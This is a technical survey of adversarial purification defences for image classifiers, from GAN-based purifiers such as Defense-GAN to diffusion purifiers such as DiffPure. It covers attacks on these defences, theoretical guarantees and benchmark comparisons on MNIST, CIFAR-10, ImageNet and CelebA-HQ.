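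The table gives accuracy on the MNIST test set under a 40-step PGD attack with full access to the classifier. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances standard accuracy against robustness. All three classifiers were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

| ℓ2 budget of the attack | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | With latent-space pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
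| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The improvement from 91.88% to 96.26% removes about half of the remaining errors. The second row is more surprising, because raising the budget by two thirds lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by 14 to 22 points but this one's by only one point. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness beyond the training budget. It may be, but Athalye and colleagues list an attack that hardly improves with a larger budget among the symptoms of gradient masking. The evaluation used only PGD and came a year before AutoAttack, so the 95% in particular needs testing against stronger attacks.

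The resulting system is also no longer a purifier, because the image goes straight to the classifier at test time. The generative model, here the decoder of an autoencoder rather than a GAN, only supplies training examples. If too many of the training pairs were generated, the classifier could fit the generator's artefacts and do no better than chance on real digits.

### PixelDefend: the same idea without a GAN

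PixelDefend, the purifier that Song and colleagues proposed alongside their study of low-probability images, has no latent code and no search through a generator's range. It broke down all the same. It uses a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, which predicts the values of an image one at a time from the values before them, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

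p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The purifier looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. Finding it exactly is intractable, and when Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, it usually made the image less probable. PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy method. It goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the one within 16 levels of it (on CIFAR-10) that has the highest probability under the model, given the values already chosen. This range has to be wide enough to remove the perturbation, but if it is too wide, all images drift towards the single most probable image and lose their classes.

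On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered the standard accuracy of one classifier from 92% to about 85%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy under the strongest of five attacks from 0% to 46%. Adding adversarial training on FGSM examples raised that accuracy to about 70%. All these attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier.

Song and colleagues considered an attack on the complete system and gave reasons to expect it to be hard. They built a differentiable version of PixelDefend and attacked it, but the unrolled network was so deep that its gradients vanished, and the attack produced images identical to the originals. Generating 100 of them took about ten hours. They also argued that because the classifier and the PixelCNN were trained separately, a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. They promised to release their code and invited attacks.

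Athalye and colleagues cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9% with BPDA, an attack that runs the real purifier on the forward pass but replaces it with a simple stand-in on the backward pass. The stand-in gives useful gradients because PixelDefend never changes a pixel value by more than 16 levels, which keeps its output close to its input. When they used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely, because the attacker learned nothing about what the purifier does to each image.

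"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" gives little weight to the argument that a defence is more robust because attacking it takes longer. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, and attacking one takes one second and the other ten, the paper considers the slower one no more robust. The same reasoning applies to the time needed to attack through Defense-GAN's unrolled loop and to the ten hours cited for attacking PixelDefend.

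Athalye and colleagues' more damaging finding was that PixelDefend added no robustness to a classifier adversarially trained on PGD examples, a much stronger baseline than FGSM training. Song and colleagues had seen large gains because their FGSM-trained classifier scored 0% on its own at this budget, and because their attacks did not target the purifier.

### Attacks that turn the purifier against the image

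Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN in 2017, in the first and simplest of the early attacks. They noticed that it was very similar to the autoencoder defence MagNet. APE-GAN restores an image in one pass through an ordinary network, so there was no loop to unroll, and they could run the existing CW attack on the purifier and classifier together. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and could make the system output a wrong label chosen in advance.

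APE-GAN raised the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. MagNet had done slightly better on MNIST, where it raised the perturbation needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack from 1.64 to 2.25, but that attacker had to train copies of the autoencoders instead of using the real ones. Shen and colleagues had found APE-GAN effective against five attacks, but none of those attacks took the purifier into account.

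APE-GAN was supposed to bring attacked images back towards the originals, but Carlini and Wagner also found that it moved these images further away on average. The mean distance from the originals was 4.3 for the adversarial images and 5.8 for the restored ones. Faint lines in the input came out darker.

Something similar is possible with PixelDefend, which can move each value by up to 16 levels, twice as far as an attacker with a budget of 8. A purifier must be able to change values to undo a perturbation, but this also lets it enlarge one. If the attacker can find a small change that sends PixelDefend in the wrong direction, a purified value may end up as many as 24 levels from the original.

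### Images the generator cannot produce

GAN purifiers can also fail without an attacker, because projection works only if the generator can closely match each clean image, and in practice it can't for many images. This poor coverage lowers standard accuracy as well as robust accuracy, whereas misclassified images in the generator's range cause errors only when an attacker searches for them.

The main suspected cause is mode collapse. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured it in GANs trained on varied scenes. They ran a segmentation network, which labels the objects in a picture, on real and generated images and compared how often each kind of object appeared. Some kinds were missing from the generated images. They then took individual photographs containing those objects and looked for the GAN's closest reconstruction of each, to see what it left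 out. If a purifier's generator never produces the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise, the projection will replace that object with something else, and even an accurate classifier will mislabel the image.

Reconstruction tests coverage directly, and other researchers have used it solely for that purpose. *GANs for Biological Image Synthesis* (2017) tested for mode collapse by checking how well trained generators could reproduce images they had not seen. Wasserstein GANs, the type used in Defense-GAN, did better than ordinary ones, probably because they suffer less from mode collapse.

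However, Samangouei and colleagues originally tested Defense-GAN on easy images of digits, clothing and cropped faces. They did not report results on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes appear in many poses and settings, so Athalye and colleagues used MNIST for their attack. Samangouei and colleagues concede that the defence relies on the GAN's expressive power and will perform worse on both clean and attacked images if the GAN is poor.

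Later tests on CIFAR-10 support this, though they come from researchers proposing rival methods. Santhanam and Grnarova tested Defense-GAN with a classifier whose standard accuracy was 78%. Under five attacks aimed at the classifier alone, accuracy with Defense-GAN was between 35% and 47%. Under the mildest attack, it was 45% both before and after purification. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) compared Defense-GAN's reconstructions with those of an image-to-image network. Defense-GAN's had high error and had lost the features needed for classification, to the point that people could not recognise the object.

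*HGAN* (2021) tried to fix the generator itself, training it with help from an autoregressive model to make it less prone to mode collapse. The paper then used this generator in Defense-GAN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But its robustness tests included white-box FGSM, a single-step attack that had already given misleadingly good results for the original Defense-GAN. A high score under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who works around the search loop.

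### What a better generator could cure

A better generator would fix the coverage problem, more or less by definition, and there is some direct evidence for this. When Santhanam and Grnarova purified adversarial images of house numbers with GANs from successive stages of training, accuracy rose unevenly as the GAN improved.

Even if a generator could produce every natural image and nothing else, its range would still include every natural image that the classifier gets wrong, such as the errors on the ordinary test set, because those errors depend on the classifier. A perfect projection onto the range would leave these images unchanged.

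A better generator would probably help somewhat, since it would at least stop producing the malformed digits and half-blended faces on which classifiers are least reliable. But a generator that can produce a wider range of images also gives the attacker more images close to any given photograph to choose from. If it could produce any image, projection would change nothing and provide no defence. A more accurate search would reconstruct clean images better, but it would also remove the accidental noise that defeated the first attack by Athalye and colleagues.

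The remaining option is to change the classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their latent-space training. That gives up one of the main attractions of purification, which was leaving the classifier unchanged.

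## Diffusion purifiers: adding noise and then removing it

A GAN purifier replaces its input with the closest image that its generator can produce. Later purifiers alter the input itself in many small steps, each moving it towards images that are more probable under a generative model. They do not need to find a latent code, so the defence no longer depends on a generator being able to closely reproduce every clean photograph.

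### Purifying by Langevin sampling

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used an energy-based model, a network U that gives each image a single number called its energy. Images with low energy are probable:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is intractable for images, but the gradient of log p(x) doesn't depend on it, and a purifier needs only the gradient. Starting from the suspect image X₀, the purifier repeats the Langevin update

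Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ − (τ²/2)∇U(Xₖ) + τξₖ

where τ is a small step size and ξₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term lowers the energy, and the noise term keeps the image moving about.

After enough updates, the image is a random sample from the distribution the model has learned and no longer depends on the starting image. This removes the perturbation, but it also removes the original object. However, the process tends to stay close to images that resemble the starting image for a long time before it reaches another class. The defence works if the perturbation disappears during that time.

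Hill and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations take a long time to disappear. With 100 updates or fewer, their purifier had almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. Robustness then rose gradually and levelled off at about 2,000 updates, and the team used 1,500. Earlier energy-based purifiers had used about ten. Longer runs didn't help them much, because most energy-based models produce realistic images in short runs but oversaturated ones in long runs. Hill and colleagues fixed this by changing the training algorithm partway through training. They also averaged the classifier's outputs over 150 purified copies of each image, so that an unlucky draw of noise would not count as a successful attack.

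Their system classified 84.12% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it scored 78.91% against an attack on the classifier alone and 54.90% against BPDA with EOT, which took the purifier into account. PixelDefend had scored 9% under BPDA. In the same comparison, adversarially trained classifiers scored between 45.8% and 62.5% under PGD, so purifying images for an ordinary classifier was now competitive with adversarial training, though not better. The evaluation covered the whole test set and took two and a half days on four graphics cards.

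Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, changed the model, the update and the starting point. An energy-based model learns the energy, and its gradient is a by-product that may be inaccurate even where the energy is nearly right. Yoon and colleagues instead trained a network s to output the score function directly. They added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x, giving a noisy image x̃, and trained the network to minimise

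||x̃ + σ²s(x̃) − x||²

so that a step in the direction s(x̃) leads back to the clean image. They repeated this at many noise levels. Since the network has learned to denoise, which is close to what a purifier has to do, it needs far fewer steps than Langevin sampling with an energy-based model.

They also stopped adding noise at each update and instead added it all at once before the first. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, about eight times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 permits. It is meant to drown out the perturbation and make the input look like the noisy images on which the network was trained.

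With this initial noise, the system averaged 86.14% standard accuracy and 70.01% accuracy under BPDA with EOT over ten runs. Without it, standard accuracy rose to 90.60%, and accuracy under plain BPDA was 76.87%. But a black-box attack that estimated gradients from the system's outputs reduced the noiseless version's accuracy to 47.6%, while the version with initial noise kept 80.80%. The noiseless version's drop is a sign of gradient masking, so the 76.87% overstated its robustness.

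The initial noise helped only against small changes. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and bad weather, the noisy version scored 77.45% and the noiseless one 80.49%. Yoon and colleagues explain that these corruptions have no size limit, so a fixed amount of noise cannot cover them.

### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, kept the initial noise but replaced the steps after it with the reverse process of a diffusion model. Their purifier, DiffPure, uses existing diffusion models without further training. They acknowledge that it closely resembles *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method.

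A diffusion model has a time scale that runs from t = 0, a clean image, to t = 1, almost pure noise. DiffPure noises the attacked image xₐ up to a chosen timestep t*, which it can do in a single calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value, and

α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

where β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time s. As t* increases, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise grows.

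The purifier then solves the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

Time runs backwards, so dt is negative. In each step, the first term restores a little of the image's lost contrast, the score function s moves the image towards more probable images, and dw adds a small amount of fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so a run from t* = 0.1 calls the network about 100 times.

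For CIFAR-10 they used a model from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), in which β rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1 the integral is

0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095

which gives α ≈ 0.896, and the noised image is about 0.947xₐ + 0.322n. The model represents pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). That scale is twice as wide as the usual one, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise in each pixel value is therefore some five times as large as the largest change the attacker can make to it.

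DiffPure adds less noise than Yoon and colleagues did, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 compared with their 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, after allowing for the faded image. It still scored higher under the same kind of attack, 81.40% against 70.01%, so its advantage can't come from adding more noise at the start.

One likely reason is that its score function depends on t, which gives the network a different denoising direction for each noise level. Langevin sampling uses a single score function throughout. Nie and colleagues tested the difference by running their own diffusion model as a Langevin purifier, using only the score at t = 0, and tuning the settings by grid search. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.54%, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure, although standard accuracy was similar. They suggest that a score function for clean images gives poor directions when the input is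 noisy or perturbed. (Removing the fresh noise from DiffPure's reverse steps did nearly as much harm, so randomness may also be part of the explanation.)

### The shrinking gap between clean and attacked images

Nie and colleagues offer two theorems in support of the method. The first concerns the noising step. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let pₜ and qₜ be the same distributions after noising to time t. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D(pₜ‖qₜ) measures how easily one can tell samples of pₜ from samples of qₜ. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and its unit, when calculated with natural logarithms, is the nat. Theorem 3.1 is that this gap never grows. The proof gives its rate of change as

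∂D(pₜ‖qₜ)/∂t = −½β(t) · F(pₜ‖qₜ)

where F, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared difference between the score functions of the two distributions. F is positive unless the distributions are the same, so the gap keeps shrinking as the noise increases. The attack doesn't matter, as long as the noised densities are smooth and fall off quickly far from the data.

The theorem is general, but it doesn't give the size of the gap at t*. Adding the same random noise to two distributions makes them harder to tell apart, or at least no easier. Nie and colleagues infer that some t* brings the gap below any chosen tolerance, but by that timestep the noise might also have erased the object in the image.

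A calculation for one image shows how far there is to go. Suppose that an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255. On the model's scale, the perturbation a then has a squared length of about 12.1. After noising, the clean and attacked versions are two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and slightly different centres, and the KL divergence between them is

α‖a‖² / 2(1 − α) = (0.896 × 12.1) / (2 × 0.104) ≈ 52 nats

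With a number this large, someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation would misjudge whether a noised image came from the clean or the perturbed version about once in six million attempts.

Noise five times the size of the perturbation hides so little of it because the noise points in a random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Only a tiny part of the noise lies along the perturbation. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the faded perturbation has a length of about 3.3, ten times as much. Reducing the divergence to 1 nat would take t* ≈ 0.44, at which point the image has 38% of its original contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.93.

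The theorem, however, is about the whole population of images, for which 52 nats is only an upper limit. The population gap could be much smaller, since a noised photograph of an attacked frog may look just like a noised photograph of some other, clean frog. A denoiser also has neither the clean image nor the perturbation to compare with, so a trace left in the noised image may not survive purification. Still, the noise alone doesn't erase the perturbation, and an attacker who knows the purifier can look for perturbations that its reverse process will preserve.

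*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out another gap in the argument. Even if pₜ and qₜ were identical at t* and the reverse process were perfect, the theorem would guarantee only that the purified images, taken together, look like clean images, not that each image keeps its class. A purifier that turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat could satisfy the theorem, as long as the two were equally common. The paper illustrates this with data in two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. Noise moves a point from the first cluster towards the middle, and the reverse process then moves it to the second. The paper calls this a purification error, and it can happen without any attack.

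### How far the purified image can move

Theorem 3.2 does deal with individual images. It limits the distance between the clean image x and the purified image x̂. If the length of the score function never exceeds C_s/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(exp(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γC_s

where γ is half the integral of β up to t*, and C_δ grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. The last two terms both increase with t*, so the theorem supports the warning that too much noise destroys the image.

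The bound can't explain why adding any noise should help. Its right-hand side still includes the full size of the perturbation, ‖a‖, and it is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged.

The bound is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, at 95% probability, the middle term is about 27.5, compared with 3.5 for a perturbation that uses the full budget. A distance of 27.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 63 of the 255 brightness levels. The last term loosens the bound further because C_s must be large: score functions are roughly inversely proportional to the noise level and become very large as t approaches zero.

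Neither theorem, then, shows that purified images are classified correctly. The case for DiffPure rests on its experiments.

### Attacking DiffPure with its own gradients

Those experiments used a stronger attack than earlier work on purifiers had. Hill and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues had relied on BPDA, which saves memory by not differentiating through the real purifier. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The solver recomputes the intermediate images as it works back from the purified image to the noised one, so memory use stays constant.

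This gives the true gradient only if the numerical errors are small. Nie and colleagues checked it on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where they could calculate the exact gradient, and the error shrank steadily as they shortened the steps. The check doesn't establish how accurate the gradients were for a deep network on real images, which is a much harder case.

The full-gradient attack was stronger than BPDA. With t* = 0.1 and the same CIFAR-10 classifier, DiffPure scored 81.40% under BPDA with EOT and 70.64% under AutoAttack. This 11-point difference suggests that the earlier purifiers' BPDA scores of 54.90% and 70.01% were also too high. DiffPure's 81.40% is the appropriate score for comparison with those two purifiers, and its 70.64% is the appropriate one for comparison with adversarial training.

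Nie and colleagues also ran both versions of AutoAttack, one for deterministic defences and one for random ones, and reported the lower accuracy. They then tried attacks that should be weaker. Adversarial examples made for the classifier alone left DiffPure with 89.58% accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack left it with 85.42%. Both figures are above 70.64%, as expected if the white-box gradients are informative. An attack that only tried to make the purified image differ from the input left accuracy at 85.04%, compared with 75.91% for an attack on the whole system.

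These checks argue against a gross failure of the attack. They can't show that the attack was close to the best possible one.

### DiffPure against adversarial training in 2022

In the results as published, purification beat adversarial training for the first time on the standard benchmarks. The table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture that used no extra training images. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

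| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Adversarial training | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% / 65.24% | 89.02% / 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79% / 78.32% | 91.03% / 78.58% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 64.02% / 37.89% | 67.79% / 40.93% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% / 39.25% | 71.16% / 44.39% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 66.50% / 35.50% | 73.63% / 43.18% |

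The gains are clearest under ℓ∞ attacks. Under the ℓ2 attack, the two methods perform about the same, and DiffPure is very slightly worse with a larger classifier. The largest gain on ImageNet is for DeiT-S, a transformer. The usual adversarial training recipes don't work well for transformers, but DiffPure needs no special recipe because it doesn't change the classifier.

Attacking the purifier was so slow that Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 test images, which gives a score near 70% a standard error of about two points. They ran most of the adversarially trained classifiers on the same images, which makes the comparison fairer, but these images seem slightly easier than the full test set. The classifier listed at 65.24% in the table scores 63.44% on the full test set, and the ResNet-50 listed at 37.89% scores 34.96%. DiffPure's scores may be inflated by a similar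 amount. Its three-point lead on ResNet-50 is the least certain, since Nie and colleagues give an uncertainty of about two points for DiffPure's figure. For DeiT-S, the adversarial training score comes from another paper and was not measured on the same 512 images.

Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure against several kinds of attack, a setting that better suits purification. They used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and a spatial attack called StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure used the same t* of 0.125 throughout. PAT, in the table, is a form of adversarial training that uses a measure of perceptual similarity and aims to cover unfamiliar attacks.

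| Defence | Standard | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on the spatial attack | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The classifier trained on spatial attacks fails almost completely against the other two kinds, and the two trained on changes to pixel values do badly against the spatial attack. DiffPure was not trained on any of the three, yet it does best against all of them. On the spatial attack, it leads the specialised classifier by only about one point and PAT by more than eight, but its lead under the other attacks is very large. This table is probably the result that best explains why so many researchers took up diffusion purifiers, because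 purification was originally meant to protect against unforeseen attacks and the GAN purifiers had not done so.

Feeding DiffPure's output to an adversarially trained classifier improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. However, this combination loses the advantage of protecting an existing classifier without retraining it.

### How much noise to add

The choice of t* controls the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steadily as t* increases, because the noise hides more of each object and the reverse process must generate a replacement. Robust accuracy first rises, as the noise covers more of the perturbation, and then falls for the same reason as standard accuracy. Under BPDA with EOT, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% and lowered standard accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%.

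The best value of t* depends on the attack. The main CIFAR-10 experiments use 0.1 against the ℓ∞ attack and 0.075 against the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 perturbation should take less noise to hide, because a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 has only a twelfth of the squared length of an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. (Nie and colleagues swap the two t* values when discussing the best choices, though they still conclude that the ℓ2 attack perturbs images the least.) The spatial attack needs the most noise, with a best value of 0.15.

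A defender has to choose t* without knowing which attack will come, just as users of Defense-GAN had to choose how long to search. A poor choice of t* seems less harmful than a poor choice of search length, since a t* of 0.125 worked reasonably well against all three attacks.

Colour-related corruptions are a problem at any t* because diffusion models are sensitive to colour, and Nie and colleagues state that DiffPure cannot defend against them.

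### Guiding the reverse process with the input

After DiffPure adds noise to the image, its reverse process does not use the original input again. With a large t*, the result can drift into another class. Several later designs therefore guide the reverse process with information from the input, to try to add more noise without losing the object.

At each reverse step, GDMP, another purifier from 2022, compares the current image with the attacked input, noised to the same level, and adjusts the image to make the two more alike. Because the attacked input contains the perturbation, a strong enough adjustment will bring the perturbation back, much as Defense-GAN's longest searches did.

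Nie and colleagues had included a similar pull in the Langevin version of their purifier. It minimised the energy

−log p(x) + ‖xₐ − x‖² / 2σ²

in which a larger σ² means a weaker pull towards the attacked image xₐ. This closely resembles the objective of the GAN purifier Cowboy. Of the six values of σ² in their grid search, from 0.001 to 100, the largest worked best. In other words, the purifier did best with the pull almost switched off. That result doesn't settle the matter for GDMP, because Langevin sampling starts at the attacked image and stays near it for a while anyway, whereas a heavily noised image has more need of a guide.

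MimicDiffusion tries to keep the benefit of guidance without the perturbation by imitating the guidance that the clean image would have given. It measures how close the generated image is to the input by the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. The gradient of that distance depends on whether each pixel value is too high or too low, but not on the size of the difference. A small perturbation therefore changes the guidance only where the two images are already so close that it reverses the sign of their difference.

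Guidance can also come from a classifier, which steers the reverse process towards a particular class. Nguyen and colleagues consider this highly risky because the classifier must classify the image before purification is complete. If the perturbation fools it, the guidance moves the image further into the wrong class, away from the decision boundary, which makes the error harder to correct. To address this risk, adversarially guided diffusion takes its guidance from an auxiliary network trained on adversarial examples. Its protection therefore depends partly on adversarial training, which tends to be weak against attacks that the training didn't include.

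### Training the diffusion model on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model has learned to denoise clean images. During purification it receives something slightly different:

√α · (x + a) + √(1 − α) · n

The network has to separate this into an image and noise, but it was not trained on inputs containing the term √α · a. If the network treats the perturbation as part of the image, the reverse process will restore it. The 52 nats of divergence in the CIFAR-10 example mean that plenty of the perturbation remains to be restored.

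ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) trains the reverse process to start from a noised adversarial image and end at the clean original, so the network learns to remove the adversarial perturbation as well as the noise. This addresses the weakness that the first theorem leaves open, because the method no longer relies on noise to make clean and attacked images indistinguishable.

But training now requires adversarial examples, and so an attack and at least one target classifier. APE-GAN, which also learned from attacked images, did much worse against attacks with a larger budget than the one used in training. A diffusion model is much more capable than APE-GAN's small network, and the noise should hide some of the differences between attacks. Even so, experiments must show that a purifier trained on attacked images works against unseen attacks, whereas that claim follows from the design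 of a purifier trained only on clean images.

### Adding more noise on purpose

Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier diffusion purifiers used too little noise in order to protect the content of clean images. Their purifier, NADD, uses much more noise in the forward process and injects extra noise during the reverse process. It also corrects the image repeatedly during the reverse process to keep the object recognisable.

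The correction aims for a ring. A simple way to preserve the object would be to require the purified image x̂ to stay within some distance κ_max of the input. But an adversarial example usually sits close to a decision boundary, and much of the region immediately around it belongs to the wrong class. NADD therefore also sets a minimum distance:

κ_min < distance between x̂ and the input < κ_max

The purified image has to be far enough from the adversarial example to escape the attack, but not so far that it shows a different object. Nguyen and colleagues argue that keeping it within this range of distances makes it less likely to end up in the wrong class. It still can, depending on the shape of the nearby classes, because some images within that range may belong to the wrong class.

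NADD is built on the diffusion framework from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, which needs fewer than 38 steps, whereas the earlier framework divided the process into 1,000. Using fewer steps saves time and makes it practical to differentiate through the whole purifier, so the evaluation doesn't have to rely on BPDA or the adjoint method.

On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Nguyen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack. By their count, this is 2.07 points above the previous best, and they describe it as a record for both purification and adversarial training. DiffPure's published score in 2022 was slightly higher, at 44.39% with a WideResNet-50-2, so their comparison presumably uses a different classifier or lower, re-measured scores for earlier purifiers. The two published numbers therefore don't show how NADD compares with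 DiffPure.

Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that more noise plays an important role in "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If the extra noise only makes the attacker's gradient estimates worse, the gain is just gradient masking, though they maintain that NADD does not rely on it.

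## GAN and diffusion purifiers under the same attack

Most of the results behind the switch to diffusion purifiers do not compare them with GAN purifiers. Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on images of digits, clothing and small cropped faces. Nie and colleagues obtained DiffPure's best-known scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 comparison includes PixelDefend and two earlier purifiers that use Langevin sampling, but no GAN. The attacks and budgets also differ, so comparing Defense-GAN's 98.8% on MNIST with DiffPure's 70.64% on CIFAR-10 does not show which kind of model purifies better.

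Nie and colleagues also compared GAN and diffusion purifiers directly, on photographs of faces. DiffPure performed clearly better, but the attack was probably too weak to show how large its advantage is.

### A shared test on faces

The test used CelebA-HQ and two classifiers, one that detects whether a person is wearing glasses and one that detects whether the person is smiling. Nie and colleagues chose faces because the rival generative models perform well on them. This choice suited the GAN, since poor coverage of varied scenes is a likely reason for Defense-GAN's weak results on CIFAR-10.

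The GAN was StyleGAN2, a 2020 model that produces far more realistic faces than the small generators in the purifiers of 2017 and 2018. The test also included NVAE, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which rebuilds each image from a compact code. DiffPure ran at t* = 0.4 and t* = 0.5, compared with 0.1 on CIFAR-10. If the face model adds noise at the same rate as the CIFAR-10 model, an image noised to t* = 0.5 keeps about 28% of its contrast, and the reverse process must regenerate much of the face.

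Every purifier was tested against BPDA with EOT at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues chose this attack because most earlier purifiers contain an optimisation or sampling loop, which in their view ruled out using AutoAttack directly.

To purify a face with StyleGAN2, one first has to find a latent code for it. All three inversion methods in the test look for an extended code, known as w+, which has a separate vector for each layer of the generator. The extra freedom allows a closer match to a given photograph. The methods differ in how they find the code:

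- **Optimisation** adjusts the code over 500 steps to make the generated face resemble the input. Defense-GAN does much the same, but it compares pixel values, whereas this method uses a perceptual distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. The original version takes 1,000 steps, but Nie and colleagues saw little change after 500.
- **An encoder**, a separately trained network called pixel2style2pixel, reads the photograph and outputs a code in one pass. There is no search.
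- **The combined method** takes the encoder's code as its starting point and then runs 500 steps of optimisation.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Purifier | Glasses, standard | Glasses, robust | Smiling, standard | Smiling, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43 | 0.00 | 93.55 | 0.00 |
| GAN, optimisation | 97.76 | 10.80 | 93.49 | 3.41 |
| GAN, encoder and optimisation | 99.37 | 26.37 | 93.68 | 0.78 |
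| GAN, encoder | 93.95 | 75.00 | 90.55 | 40.40 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 93.87 | 89.47 | 89.78 | 55.73 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.77 | 90.63 | 87.62 | 59.12 |

DiffPure is the most robust on both tasks. At t* = 0.5, it leads the best GAN purifier by 15.63 points on glasses and 18.72 points on smiling. (Nie and colleagues report the second margin as 18.78, which doesn't match their table.) With their default sample of 512 images, scores like these have a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain leads this large.

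### Faithful copies and poor defences

The choice of inversion method affects the score much more than the choice between a GAN and a diffusion model. On glasses, StyleGAN2 scores 10.80% with optimisation and 75.00% with the encoder, a difference of 64 points. On smiling, the best and worst inversion methods are about 40 points apart. Testing only the optimisation method, which is the closest of the three to Defense-GAN, would have suggested that diffusion was ahead by 80 points.

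The combined method starts from the encoder's code, which on its own gives 75.00% robust accuracy on glasses, and improves the match over 500 steps. Standard accuracy rises from 93.95% to 99.37%, so the reconstructions get better. But robust accuracy falls to 26.37% on glasses, and on smiling it falls from 40.40% to 0.78%.

The rest of the table shows the same pattern. The three purifiers with more than 97% standard accuracy on glasses all have less than 27% robust accuracy, and the VAE, which has the highest standard accuracy, has 0%. A purifier that reproduces every detail of a face can also reproduce the perturbation. Defense-GAN had a mild version of this problem on MNIST, where its longest searches lowered accuracy under attack by about two points. The effect is far larger with a much better generator.

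DiffPure and the encoder may therefore owe part of their robustness to discarding detail. The fairest way to compare the two families is to hold standard accuracy roughly equal. On glasses, the encoder and DiffPure at t* = 0.4 are within 0.1 points on clean faces, and DiffPure leads by 14.5 points under attack. On smiling, they are within 0.8 points on clean faces, and DiffPure leads by 15.3 under attack.

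The absolute scores are less impressive than they look because both tasks are yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would be right half the time under any attack. Under attack, the encoder scores below chance on smiling, and DiffPure scores only nine points above chance.

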